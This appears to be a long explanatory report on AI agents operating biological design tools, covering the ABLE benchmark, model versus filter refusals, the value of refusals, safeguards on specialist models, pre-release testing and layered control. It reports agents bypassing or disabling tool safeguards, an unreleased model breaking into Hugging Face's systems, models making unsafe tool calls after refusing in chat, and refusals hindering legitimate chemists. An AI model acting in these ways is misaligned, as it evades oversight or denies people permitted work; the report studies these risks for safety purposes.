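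The user gives the agent a starting structure and a goal, such as making the protein stable without changing its shape. The agent receives a summary of the current design and chooses one of three actions: change the amino acids, adjust the protein's backbone, or go back to an earlier step. The harness supplies instructions for that action, and the agent fills in the settings. Rosetta produces 128 candidate designs, the harness keeps the best ones, and the agent gets a new summary. If an action fails, the agent gets the error message and can try again.

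### Why prompting was not enough

Rosetta's documentation and many papers about it are online, so the language models' training data almost certainly covered it. Even so, good prompts often weren't enough to make them use it properly. Teneggi and colleagues tested this on one type of instruction, which penalises a design for containing too much or too little of some amino acid. They made nine requests and collected ten answers to each. The best model, GPT-5, got about 70% right.

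The researchers then invented a simpler format for these instructions and a small program to translate it for Rosetta. With this format, every model, including the small ones, got at least 89 of the 90 answers right (98.88%). The difference grows over a long task. If a design needs five such instructions, a model that gets 70% right has about a 17% chance of getting all five right, compared with about 95% for a model using the simpler format.

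In one run with the original format, the agent correctly reasoned that a design might contain too much of the amino acid proline and decided to discourage more than five prolines. But the instruction it wrote rewarded extra proline. Teneggi and colleagues found that the agent often failed to recognise such mistakes afterwards.

The model judged the outcome correctly but couldn't express its judgment in the tool's language, so its judgment didn't govern what the tool did. This is a problem for the judgment view that is unrelated to refusals, since a model trying to make a design safer could fail in the same way. A better harness helped where better values would not have, which supports the system view.

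With the simpler format, the agent's designs for eight target shapes were about as accurate as those of ProteinMPNN and BoltzGen, another specialist model. On one shape, the agent beat every alternative, including scripts that ran Rosetta without a language model. But the specialist models needed far less computing power, so someone who could already run ProteinMPNN would gain little from the agent on this task.

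The agent was more useful where the specialist models don't work. In another test, it had to insert an unusual amino acid into the core of four proteins without spoiling their shape. With GPT-5, it succeeded more often than a procedure written by human experts, which failed completely on one of the proteins. The human procedure took a few days' work and was fixed in advance, so experts who kept refining it might have caught up. The researchers checked the designs with predictions and simulations, not in a laboratory.

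### The weakest steps in a workflow

Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested similar work in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, a benchmark that gave 15 language models a protein design project whose methods could be used for medicine or misused. The researchers withheld the name of the protein, the property to change and the details of the scoring. The project has nine tasks, one for planning and eight for carrying out the plan, and each model attempted every task ten times. The prompt for each step included any correct answers it needed from earlier steps, so an early mistake did not affect later steps.

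Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on all eight steps.

| Step | Main tools provided | Gemini 3 Pro's perfect scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a structure of the protein | Web search | 100% |
| 2. Fetch and prepare the structure file | Web search, ordinary biology software | 100% |
| 3. Identify the parts that must not change | Web search | 30% |
| 4. Develop a design strategy | Web search | 30% |
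| 5. Select a design tool | Web search | 100% |
| 6. Generate designs with a specialist model | Web search, the specialist model | 50% |
| 7. Select a tool to check the designs | Web search | 100% |
| 8. Select the best designs from a specialist model's predictions | Web search, ordinary biology software | 60% |

*Share of ten attempts with a perfect score, from Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues.*

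Multiplying the eight rates gives an estimate of how often the model would complete the whole workflow. Four of the rates are 100% and don't change the result, so only the other four matter:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027

That is about 2.7%. Every other model that attempted the steps failed to get a perfect score on at least one step, so the same calculation gives zero for those models.

The third and fourth steps lower the estimate most. No specialist model supplies the answer to either, so the agent has to work out from published research what matters in this protein and what is worth trying. Perfect performance on these two steps would raise the estimate for Gemini 3 Pro from 2.7% to 30%, while perfect performance on the other six would raise it only to 9%. Better specialist models would not have made this agent reliable, because much of the difficulty lay in biological judgment.

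Judgment alone was not enough either. One model with public weights had the highest average score on the third step, apparently by answering from memory, since it hardly used its tools. But it scored almost zero on steps six and eight.

The figure of 2.7% is very rough. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and multiplying assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. A real project would be harder in some ways, because nobody would correct the agent between steps or install the tools for it. It could be easier in others, since a less than perfect answer might be good enough and a user could start again after a failure. But the user would have to recognise which attempt had worked, and that takes much of the same expertise. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

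Eleven human experts did three of the tasks without AI assistance, with time limits of one, four and two hours.

| Task | Experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a plan | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Generate designs (step 6) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Select the best designs (step 8) | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

*Average scores from 0 to 1, including partial credit, from Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues.*

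The planning scores overstate the models' ability because they count only whether a plan included the main steps, and the models did much worse on the useful details. Claude Sonnet 4 also graded the plans, including its own. The human scores on the sixth step are more informative. The seven experts who had used such tools before averaged 0.94, compared with 0.72 for the four who hadn't. The groups are tiny, but the researchers suggest that agents may help most where people lack experience with the tools rather than knowledge of the subject.

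SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports a similar pattern on a separate benchmark. Agents matched or outperformed experts with PhDs on well-documented technical procedures but had mixed results on tasks that required biological creativity.

### Whether the model or a filter refused

Seven of the 15 models in ABLE, four from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, refused every task in every run, for a total of 630 refusals. The models themselves may not have produced these refusals. If they did, this would be the strongest evidence yet for the judgment view, because the models withheld their help from a project that relied on tools more capable than they were.

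AI companies often run filters alongside their models. A filter is separate software, sometimes another trained model, that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues attribute the refusals to "content filtering" in one passage, and in another say they presumably reflect deliberate safety choices by the developers, which could mean either filters or training. Their appendix lists how often each model refused each task but doesn't separate refusals caused by filters from those caused by training.

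If the models refused, their trained judgment governed the outcome, as the judgment view predicts. If filters blocked the requests, the result supports the system view but is not evidence about the models' judgment, since a model may never have received the prompt. The difference also matters in practice because a refusal learned in training stays with the model wherever it runs, at least until someone retrains it, while a filter protects only the services that use it.

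Several results suggest that filters, rather than the models themselves, caused some of the refusals. Seven models refused 100% of the time on all nine tasks, including mundane ones like choosing software. A model's own refusals usually vary more. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, whose weights are public, refused 70% of the time on two of the tasks and never on four others. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together, yet Opus 4 refused everything and Sonnet 4 refused nothing. Different training could explain that, but a filter on only one of them is a simpler explanation.

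Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that 95% of the leading language models with safeguards filter requests or responses during use. Until 2025, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, AI companies argued that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. That year, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI accepted that their most powerful models might have such capabilities, so their case for safety had to rest on safeguards.

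This evidence doesn't prove that filters caused all 630 refusals. The developers could settle the question by running the same prompts with the filters switched off, or by publishing which part of the system stopped each request. Without that information, the result supports the view that the deployed systems can stop such requests, but it doesn't favour the judgment view over the system view.

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study from the research organisation RAND. They use the word "denial" for both a model's refusal and a filter's block. They tested seven agents on choosing biological tools and on operating two of them. Denials by models with private weights were common when a question described a risky goal or a task involved a viral protein. Questions only about what a tool does were denied much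 less often. So the models or their filters responded to the subject or purpose of the request rather than to the presence of a specialist tool.

The gap view's problem also applies to a filter that is itself a trained model, because the filter has learned to recognise certain kinds of dangerous request and may miss a new kind, as a language model might. Moving the decision from the agent to the filter helps only if the filter is better trained to make it or has information that the agent lacks.

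In ABLE, Grok 4 refused to write the plan in all ten runs, but it refused only one of the 80 runs in which it had to carry out a single step, so its refusals would rarely have affected someone who already had a plan. Six other models never refused anything. That isn't necessarily bad judgment, because researchers do similar work for legitimate reasons and the prompts presented it as research. An experiment with a matching set of plainly harmless projects would show whether those models distinguished them from these.

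### The counterfactual value of a refusal

A refusal can be sincere and consistent and still prevent very little. To know what it prevents, one has to compare what the user could achieve with this agent and what the user would achieve otherwise, either alone or with another agent. As a formula:

effect of a refusal = P(success with this agent) − P(success by the best alternative)

The table applies this to some invented cases.

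| Task and user | With this agent | Alone | With another agent | Reduction if no other agent helps | Reduction if another agent helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a published fact by web search | 95% | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 0 points |
| Operating a specialist model, as a novice | 40% | 2% | 30% | 38 points | 10 points |
| Operating a specialist model, as an expert | 70% | 65% | 68% | 5 points | 2 points |

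*All figures in the table are invented.*

The gap is often small with a search tool, as O'Brien and colleagues noted about their open-book test, unless the user needs the agent to explain what it finds.

A person can have access to a specialist model and still be unable to use it. According to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, a user normally has to understand the biology, choose a suitable tool, work from a command line, format the input correctly, write scripts, interpret technical output and combine several tools. An agent that does all this can make a large difference to what the user can do without advancing biology at all. Its refusal could make an equally large difference if the user had no other source of help.

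Nobody has yet measured that difference with these tools. ABLE compared agents with experts, and recommends that future work compare people using an agent with people working alone. Lee and colleagues found that agents could do many of the basic operations, though not consistently, and that adding biological detail to the prompt did not reliably improve the agents' results. A user's expertise might therefore add less than expected when the agent operates the tool, but their study used simple tasks and didn't test whether the resulting designs would work.

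The effect of a refusal also depends on who is refused. On ABLE's sixth step, the experts did as well as the best agent, so refusing to do that step for an expert would have prevented almost nothing. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a 2026 position paper, argues that agents do not lower barriers equally for everyone, because they are good at planning and at running structured, automated work but still struggle with hands-on laboratory skills and unexpected physical results. The paper therefore treats well-funded groups with access to automated facilities as a greater concern than a lone amateur with a chatbot. If that is right, refusing a novice may prevent a computer design that the novice could not have made in a laboratory anyway.

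A refusal also prevents less when the user can switch to a less cautious agent. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested how often models refuse dangerous questions about biology. The most cautious model refused almost all of them, the best open-weight model less than half, and the least cautious model fewer than 10%. SecureBio also estimates that models with private weights are only about four months ahead of open-weight models in capability. A refusal by the most capable model may therefore mostly delay a determined user until a less cautious model catches up. The delay could be longer for some kinds of work, because open-weight models did much worse than the leaders on the tool-heavy steps in ABLE.

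This argument can mislead developers if each applies it only to its own model. In the novice's case in the table, one developer could reason that its refusal lowers the novice's chance of success by only 10 percentage points, because a rival's agent would help. The rival could reason similarly. If both refuse, the chance falls from 40% to 2%, a drop of 38 points. The value of a refusal therefore depends heavily on whether others refuse too, and the small effect of one developer's refusal on its own is a poor reason to abandon it.

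The formula also leaves out some benefits of refusal. Looking for another agent takes time, and a user who tries several is more likely to attract attention if someone is monitoring the requests. But the formula ignores the harm refusals do, too. Each time the agent refuses a legitimate ranking, it hinders the drug company's chemists, who make far more requests than anyone with bad intentions.

### How many specialist models have safeguards

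An agent's refusal may prevent little if the user can reach the same tool another way, so it matters whether the tool has safeguards of its own. Few biological models have any. Epoch AI's database covers 1,196 AI models in biology released since September 2024, and only 3.2% have a documented safeguard. That figure includes leading language models, 95% of which have safeguards; among the other biological models, only 1.4% do. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, an earlier Epoch AI survey, found safeguards on fewer than 3% of models, with more among the most capable, so the overall share has hardly changed.

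These percentages imply that only about 17 specialist models have safeguards. Most of the 17 had additional safety training, and about a third were trained on data that excluded dangerous sequences. Only 6%, which must be one model, filter requests or results during use. The leading language models rely mostly on such filters and on access restrictions. So when an agent operates a specialist model, any check on a particular request will usually come from the agent's side.

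Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards work, and it notes that people can easily remove some of them from models with public weights. The count could also be slightly low, because a language model extracted the information from papers and may have missed some safeguards. Researchers checked every safeguard it reported, but they reviewed only 72 of the models fully by hand. Safeguards that a paper didn't mention would also be missing from the count.

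Many biological models could do little harm and don't need safeguards, so a low percentage is less alarming than it looks. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify those that might need them by assessing 57 of the most advanced tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 were rated "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they needed a closer look. The other 29 were in neither group. It would be more useful to know how many of the 13 have effective safeguards, but that can't be worked out from Epoch AI's published totals, and Epoch AI shares the details only on request.

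The index is a snapshot of a field that changes quickly. RAND is developing a successor that will track new tools continuously and give early warning of risky ones. It will also include a calculator that developers can use to assess their own tools, though RAND says the result won't be a safety certificate.

### Whether to put controls on the tool

The main argument for controlling the tool follows from the counterfactual problem. An agent's refusal affects only people who use that agent, whereas a control on the tool affects everyone who uses it, whichever agent they use, if any. Such a control can also use information the agent lacks, which is the usual reason, on the system view, for placing controls outside the model.

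NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes "managed access", in which developers would rate the risk of each tool, offer different levels of access, and check that users have a legitimate reason for theirs. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues similarly suggest giving verified researchers more access than the public. The drug company's chemists could then run the toxicity predictor without the language model having to work out who was asking.

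The main argument against this is that developers already can't control who uses many of the tools. According to Epoch AI, 58% of the models in its database have public code for running them, 23% have public weights, and fewer than 4% are available only through an interface that the developer controls. A developer can't check the identity of someone who runs a copy on their own computer. Universities also produce most of these models, and a small research group may lack the money and staff to vet its users.

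The Frontier Model Forum argues that security features inside individual tools probably won't be enough, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them, citing experimental work that RAND published in July 2026. It also expects agents to get better at approximating restricted tools from published research. A control on one tool then has the same weakness as a refusal by one agent, because the user may find a substitute.

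The agent's trained judgment matters even where the tool has its own controls, because an agent that treats a restriction as an ordinary software error, rather than respecting it, may look for a way round it. Controls that the agent cannot alter, such as permissions on a separate server, depend less on its good behaviour than checks in code it can edit.

The Frontier Model Forum concludes that protection has to involve the language model, the harness, the tools and the infrastructure they run on. It recommends extra authorisation, logs and human review for the riskiest work, and monitoring that follows a series of tool calls instead of judging each message separately. As an association of AI developers, it has some interest in sharing the responsibility with others. But ABLE supports its case for monitoring a series of calls, because Grok 4 refused the plan and then carried out nearly all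 the steps.

The Forum also wants companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers' orders. A digital design has to go through this step before it can become something physical, whichever agent or tool produced it. Screening won't catch everything, and the Forum warns that the methods must keep adapting as design tools improve.

The right place for a control on the toxicity predictor depends on who else can run the predictor. If it exists only on the company's server and outsiders can reach it only through the agent, either the agent's refusal or a permission on the server could prevent nearly all the harm the predictor could enable. If the user is an employee who can run the predictor directly, the agent's refusal prevents little. If an equally good predictor is free to download, neither the company's agent nor its server can prevent much harm, except by denying a novice the help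 they would need to use it.

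## What testing before release can show about tools attached later

A developer can test a model only with the tools available at the time, or with imitations of tools it expects. After release, other companies and users connect whatever tools they like. The model in the toxicity case may have passed all of its developer's tests and then used the predictor for the first time at the drug company.

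The developer can test the model alone, with a reference set of tools, or with simulated tools. Someone can test it again when an important new tool appears. The measured examples below involve Python and access to records, but the developers' rules also cover tools that supply specialist skill.

### The model alone

Testing the model alone shows what it can do and what it refuses when it works only in text. These tests can establish that a model is dangerous if it gives harmful help without tools, but they can't establish that it will be safe once it has them.

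In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-14B refused three quarters of the harmful requests in chat. Once it had tools, it made an unsafe call for about half of the requests it had refused. The wording of the requests also changed, so the tools may not explain the whole difference, but a developer who looked only at the chat results would have missed all of these failures.

The same thing can happen when a test measures ability. TRICE-30B solved none of the APEX 2025 mathematics problems in text but solved some with Python. If those had been dangerous tasks, a test without Python would have shown no danger. Better prompts or more attempts might have brought out some of that ability. They would reveal much less of the toxicity predictor's skill, which isn't in the language model.

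### A reference set of tools

A developer can also test every new model with the same set of tools, such as a shell, a browser, a database and a few specialist models. This would catch failures like Qwen's and make results comparable across models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, similarly calls for evaluations of dangerous capabilities to use the best available scaffolds, meaning the software that developers build around a model. One of these evaluations tests how well a model works directly with relevant tools, such as those for ordering materials online.

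These evaluations use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because OpenAI wants to know the most an attacker could get out of it. That is reasonable for measuring capability, but it deliberately removes the model's trained judgment. To find out whether that judgment still guides the model when it has tools, the developer has to separately test the version it plans to release.

A reference set also provides less evidence about new tools than the number of test runs might suggest. Suppose a developer tests 30 kinds of tools 100 times each and the model never misuses one. If future use were just like those 3,000 runs, the developer could be 95% confident that the rate of misuse was below about 0.1%. But the sample size for predicting what happens with a new kind of tool is 30, the number of kinds tested. If the model would misuse one kind of tool in ten, a random sample of 30 kinds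 would include none of those it misuses about 4% of the time (0.9 to the power of 30).

The tools used in testing aren't a random sample of the tools attached later, because nobody can sample tools that don't exist yet. More runs with the same tools don't help with this, but testing with more varied tools might. How much the variety helps depends on whether the judgment view or the gap view is right about the model being tested.

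### Simulated tools

Simulated tools, like those in PropensityBench, let evaluators test models with tools that don't exist yet. For example, someone could have tested models with a simulated toxicity predictor years before anyone built a real one.

Testing a model with a simulated tool can show what it would do with an ability it lacks, at least in the scenarios tested. It can't show whether the model could operate the real tool, which might need input in an awkward format or return results that the model misreads. It also can't fully show what the model would do after using the tool, because the tester has to invent the tool's output, and the real output might make the danger more or less obvious.

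The tester also chooses the tool's name, and the company that eventually sells the tool may give it a much blander one. The models in PropensityBench became noticeably less careful when tools had harmless-sounding names. With little extra work, a tester could run each scenario under several names and report the worst result, but the test would still cover only tools that somebody had thought of.

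### Testing again when a tool appears

Only a test with the real tool shows how a particular model and tool behave together. Such a test can also include the permissions and users of the actual deployment, which matter most on the system view. But somebody first has to notice the tool, decide it is important, and have access to both the tool and the model, and by then people may have been using the tool for months.

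Testers can't retest every combination of tools an agent might use, since 20 new tools can form 190 pairs and more than a million sets in all. They therefore need a rule for choosing which tools to retest. It would be reasonable to include tools that supply a dangerous skill the model lacks and tools whose effects nobody can undo. Another weather service could wait for the next routine test.

A retest can also go out of date. If the predictor's maker updates it to cover a new class of molecules, the model and predictor together may become more dangerous while the predictor's name and description stay the same.

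### The EU's Code of Practice

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must consider the model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to make things up) and its affordances (which include access to tools).

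This separation is useful because a company can't dismiss a risk just by showing that its model is weak on its own. The assessment should change when someone connects the toxicity predictor, even though the model is the same.

The Code's reach is limited. The European Commission says the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, those the EU's AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that following the Code is also voluntary, because companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. A firm that connects a tool to another company's model has often not made these commitments itself.

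According to the law firm BCLP, a provider sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks before putting it on the market. It then assesses the risks at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is concern that its safety framework is inadequate or isn't being followed. Yearly assessments alone would be slow to cover new tools, since a customer can connect one in an afternoon. Whether an important new tool is assessed sooner depends largely on how readily the provider treats it as a reason to doubt the earlier assessment.

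The Code's examples of safety measures include releasing a model in stages and giving its customers tools for reducing risk. The second measure could help with tools attached later, because the customer usually knows about them before the model's developer does. For example, a developer could give the drug company a set of tests to run whenever it connects a new tool.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic treat tools

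The two companies' policies count tools in different ways. OpenAI includes them in two of its definitions of "Critical" capability, the level at which a model needs safeguards even during development. One covers a model that can be connected to tools and equipment to make certain biological threats from start to finish without human help. The other covers a "tool-augmented" model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems. So a model can meet either definition even if some of its capability comes from its tools.

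OpenAI has already applied the second definition. In September 2026, its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and described what Astra could do "with the right tools and access".

Anthropic pays more attention to what a system can access. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in February refers to "capability or usage" thresholds. One threshold, which addresses the risk of sabotage, applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue goals with moderate independence. Two copies of the same model can therefore fall on different sides of this threshold if one has more access to such assets.

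Both companies accept that a test may underestimate a model. OpenAI treats any single measurement of capability as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after release. It says it accounts for this uncertainty but gives no figure. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed a model to go ahead with standard safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

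Such margins are hard to measure. In a 2024 review, included in its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold "scaling buffer" the policy required. It could not confidently predict the buffer, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. It also found that some tests had left out basic ways of improving performance, such as choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk from both problems to be low, which may have been true at the time.

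Tools make such a margin even harder to interpret. The margin was meant to cover further growth of the model, but a tool can make the system more capable without any growth. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the post-training enhancements they surveyed, some of which were tools, improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. One of these could use up nearly all of a sixfold margin, and two could easily exceed it if their effects multiply. For a skill that the weights lack entirely, such as predicting toxicity, training compute may not be a sensible unit for measuring what a tool adds.

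The policies also differ in what prompts a new evaluation of a model. OpenAI's framework covers new frontier models. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding major features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply after the change. If OpenAI added the toxicity predictor to its own product, it could well have to evaluate the model again. The rule less clearly applies when the drug company connects the predictor itself. However, OpenAI says it watches for new ways of getting more out of its models and reassesses its evaluations as needed, so it might notice a tool that many customers had adopted.

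Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule. Under a later version of the same policy, it publishes a risk report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Adding a new tool to an old model doesn't trigger an extra analysis, so the tool's effects might have to wait for the next regular report. Three to six months is still much shorter than the EU Code's maximum of a year.

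In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are organised arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now.

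A safety case would have to state its assumptions, which could help when tools are added later. OpenAI's framework lists several claims that a developer might make to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. Two of them are that the model lacks the permissions or output channels to do it, and that it can't carry out the necessary tasks independently. A new tool could make either claim false. A third is that the model consistently applies human values in novel settings, which is essentially the judgment view. That claim, if true, should still hold after a new tool is added, but it is the hardest of the three to test in advance.

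### Control in several layers

No test before release covers every tool attached later, so a developer needs protection that doesn't depend entirely on test results. Siddiqui and colleagues call for capability control, which they define as hard limits on what a system may do regardless of context. They divide the methods into three layers.

| Layer | Typical methods | Why it isn't enough alone | Use against a tool attached later |
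|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Filtering or carefully choosing the training text | The developer must find nearly all the relevant text, and much of it also has good uses | May make the model worse at operating the tool, but can't remove the tool's own skill |
| Training | Refusal training, unlearning | Often hides an ability that further training can bring back | Helps if the trained behaviour carries over to the tool |
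| System | Filters, monitoring, permissions | Filters make mistakes, and anyone running open weights can remove them | Can change as soon as somebody knows about the tool |

*The first three columns summarise the argument of Siddiqui and colleagues. The last column is an inference from it.*

The main reason to combine the layers is that they have different weaknesses. Filtering the training data can fail even if it removes every dangerous document, because a model may work out the missing knowledge from harmless facts. Siddiqui and colleagues think controls on the system are the best response to this. But those controls can't protect a model whose weights are public, and for such models the researchers think control of the training data is the most robust defence.

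Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a reward model may not capture the right preferences in situations its examples didn't cover. This weakness in the training layer matters especially for new tools. The warning is close to the gap view, and it applies to the part of training that is supposed to supply good judgment.

They also point out that current tests often can't show whether training has removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it. Nobody yet has a rigorous way to certify that an ability is absent. So even if a model tested alone shows no dangerous ability, the ability might still be in its weights, or a tool might supply it later.

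One objection is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove the dangerous parts without harming its general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that perfect removal is difficult, but reply that making an ability harder to extract still stops many attackers, since most have limited time and money.

The layers may also fail together, which is a more serious problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model's refusals, an outside filter and a monitor each miss 10% of harmful tool calls. Only one harmful call in 1,000 gets past all three if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten does if they all miss the same calls. A toxicity ranking described as routine data processing might well fool a model, a filter and a monitor that all learned from similar examples. Restricting the predictor to named chemists would add more protection than a fourth trained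 classifier, because the restriction doesn't depend on recognising the danger.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company layers its protections. OpenAI says it can't fully rely on alignment to prevent harm while it is still training and testing a model, so it depends heavily on isolation and monitoring. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems. Before each new stage, it asks whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access.

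Once the model has broader access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important. This is probably unavoidable, since a model that nobody can connect to anything isn't much use. But it means OpenAI relies more on trained judgment when customers can attach tools the company never tested.

### Open-weight models

Retesting helps only if someone can act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond to a worrying new tool by adding a filter, retraining the model or withdrawing it. When the weights are public, the developer doesn't know who has connected which tools and can't change downloaded copies. Critics can reasonably object that retesting leaves nobody responsible for these models.

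Open weights make testing easier. Most of the models in the independent experiments on refusals and tool calls were open, because researchers could attach any tool to them and look at their activations. But there is no way to correct every copy of an open model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European Commission's enforcement powers from August 2026 include recalling models. A recall could stop a company from distributing a model, but it would have little effect on copies already on people's computers.

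A developer can test a model more severely before publishing its weights. OpenAI treats the release of weights as a possible reason for a new evaluation, and says its testers should fine-tune such a model as an attacker might. This is sensible, but OpenAI acknowledges that the result is still a lower bound on the model's capabilities. A developer that can't correct a mistake after release should therefore leave a wider safety margin than one that can.

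Siddiqui and colleagues offer another reply, which is to control the training data, because this protection stays with the weights. O'Brien and colleagues showed with their filtered models that filtering works better against attempts to recover knowledge by further training than against tools that supply the missing text. Filtering also can't remove a skill that was never in the weights. But it might make the model worse at operating a specialist tool, which could matter a good deal, since the hardest steps in the protein design benchmark required biological judgment. This is worth testing on the filtered models, whose weights are public.

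The makers of specialist tools could also do some of the testing. A model's developer can't test tools that don't exist yet, but whoever builds a toxicity predictor can download the leading open-weight models and try them with it before releasing it. If the combination turned out to be dangerous, the maker could restrict access to the predictor, which would protect against its misuse with any model. But as with vetting users, small research groups might need money and outside help to do this testing.
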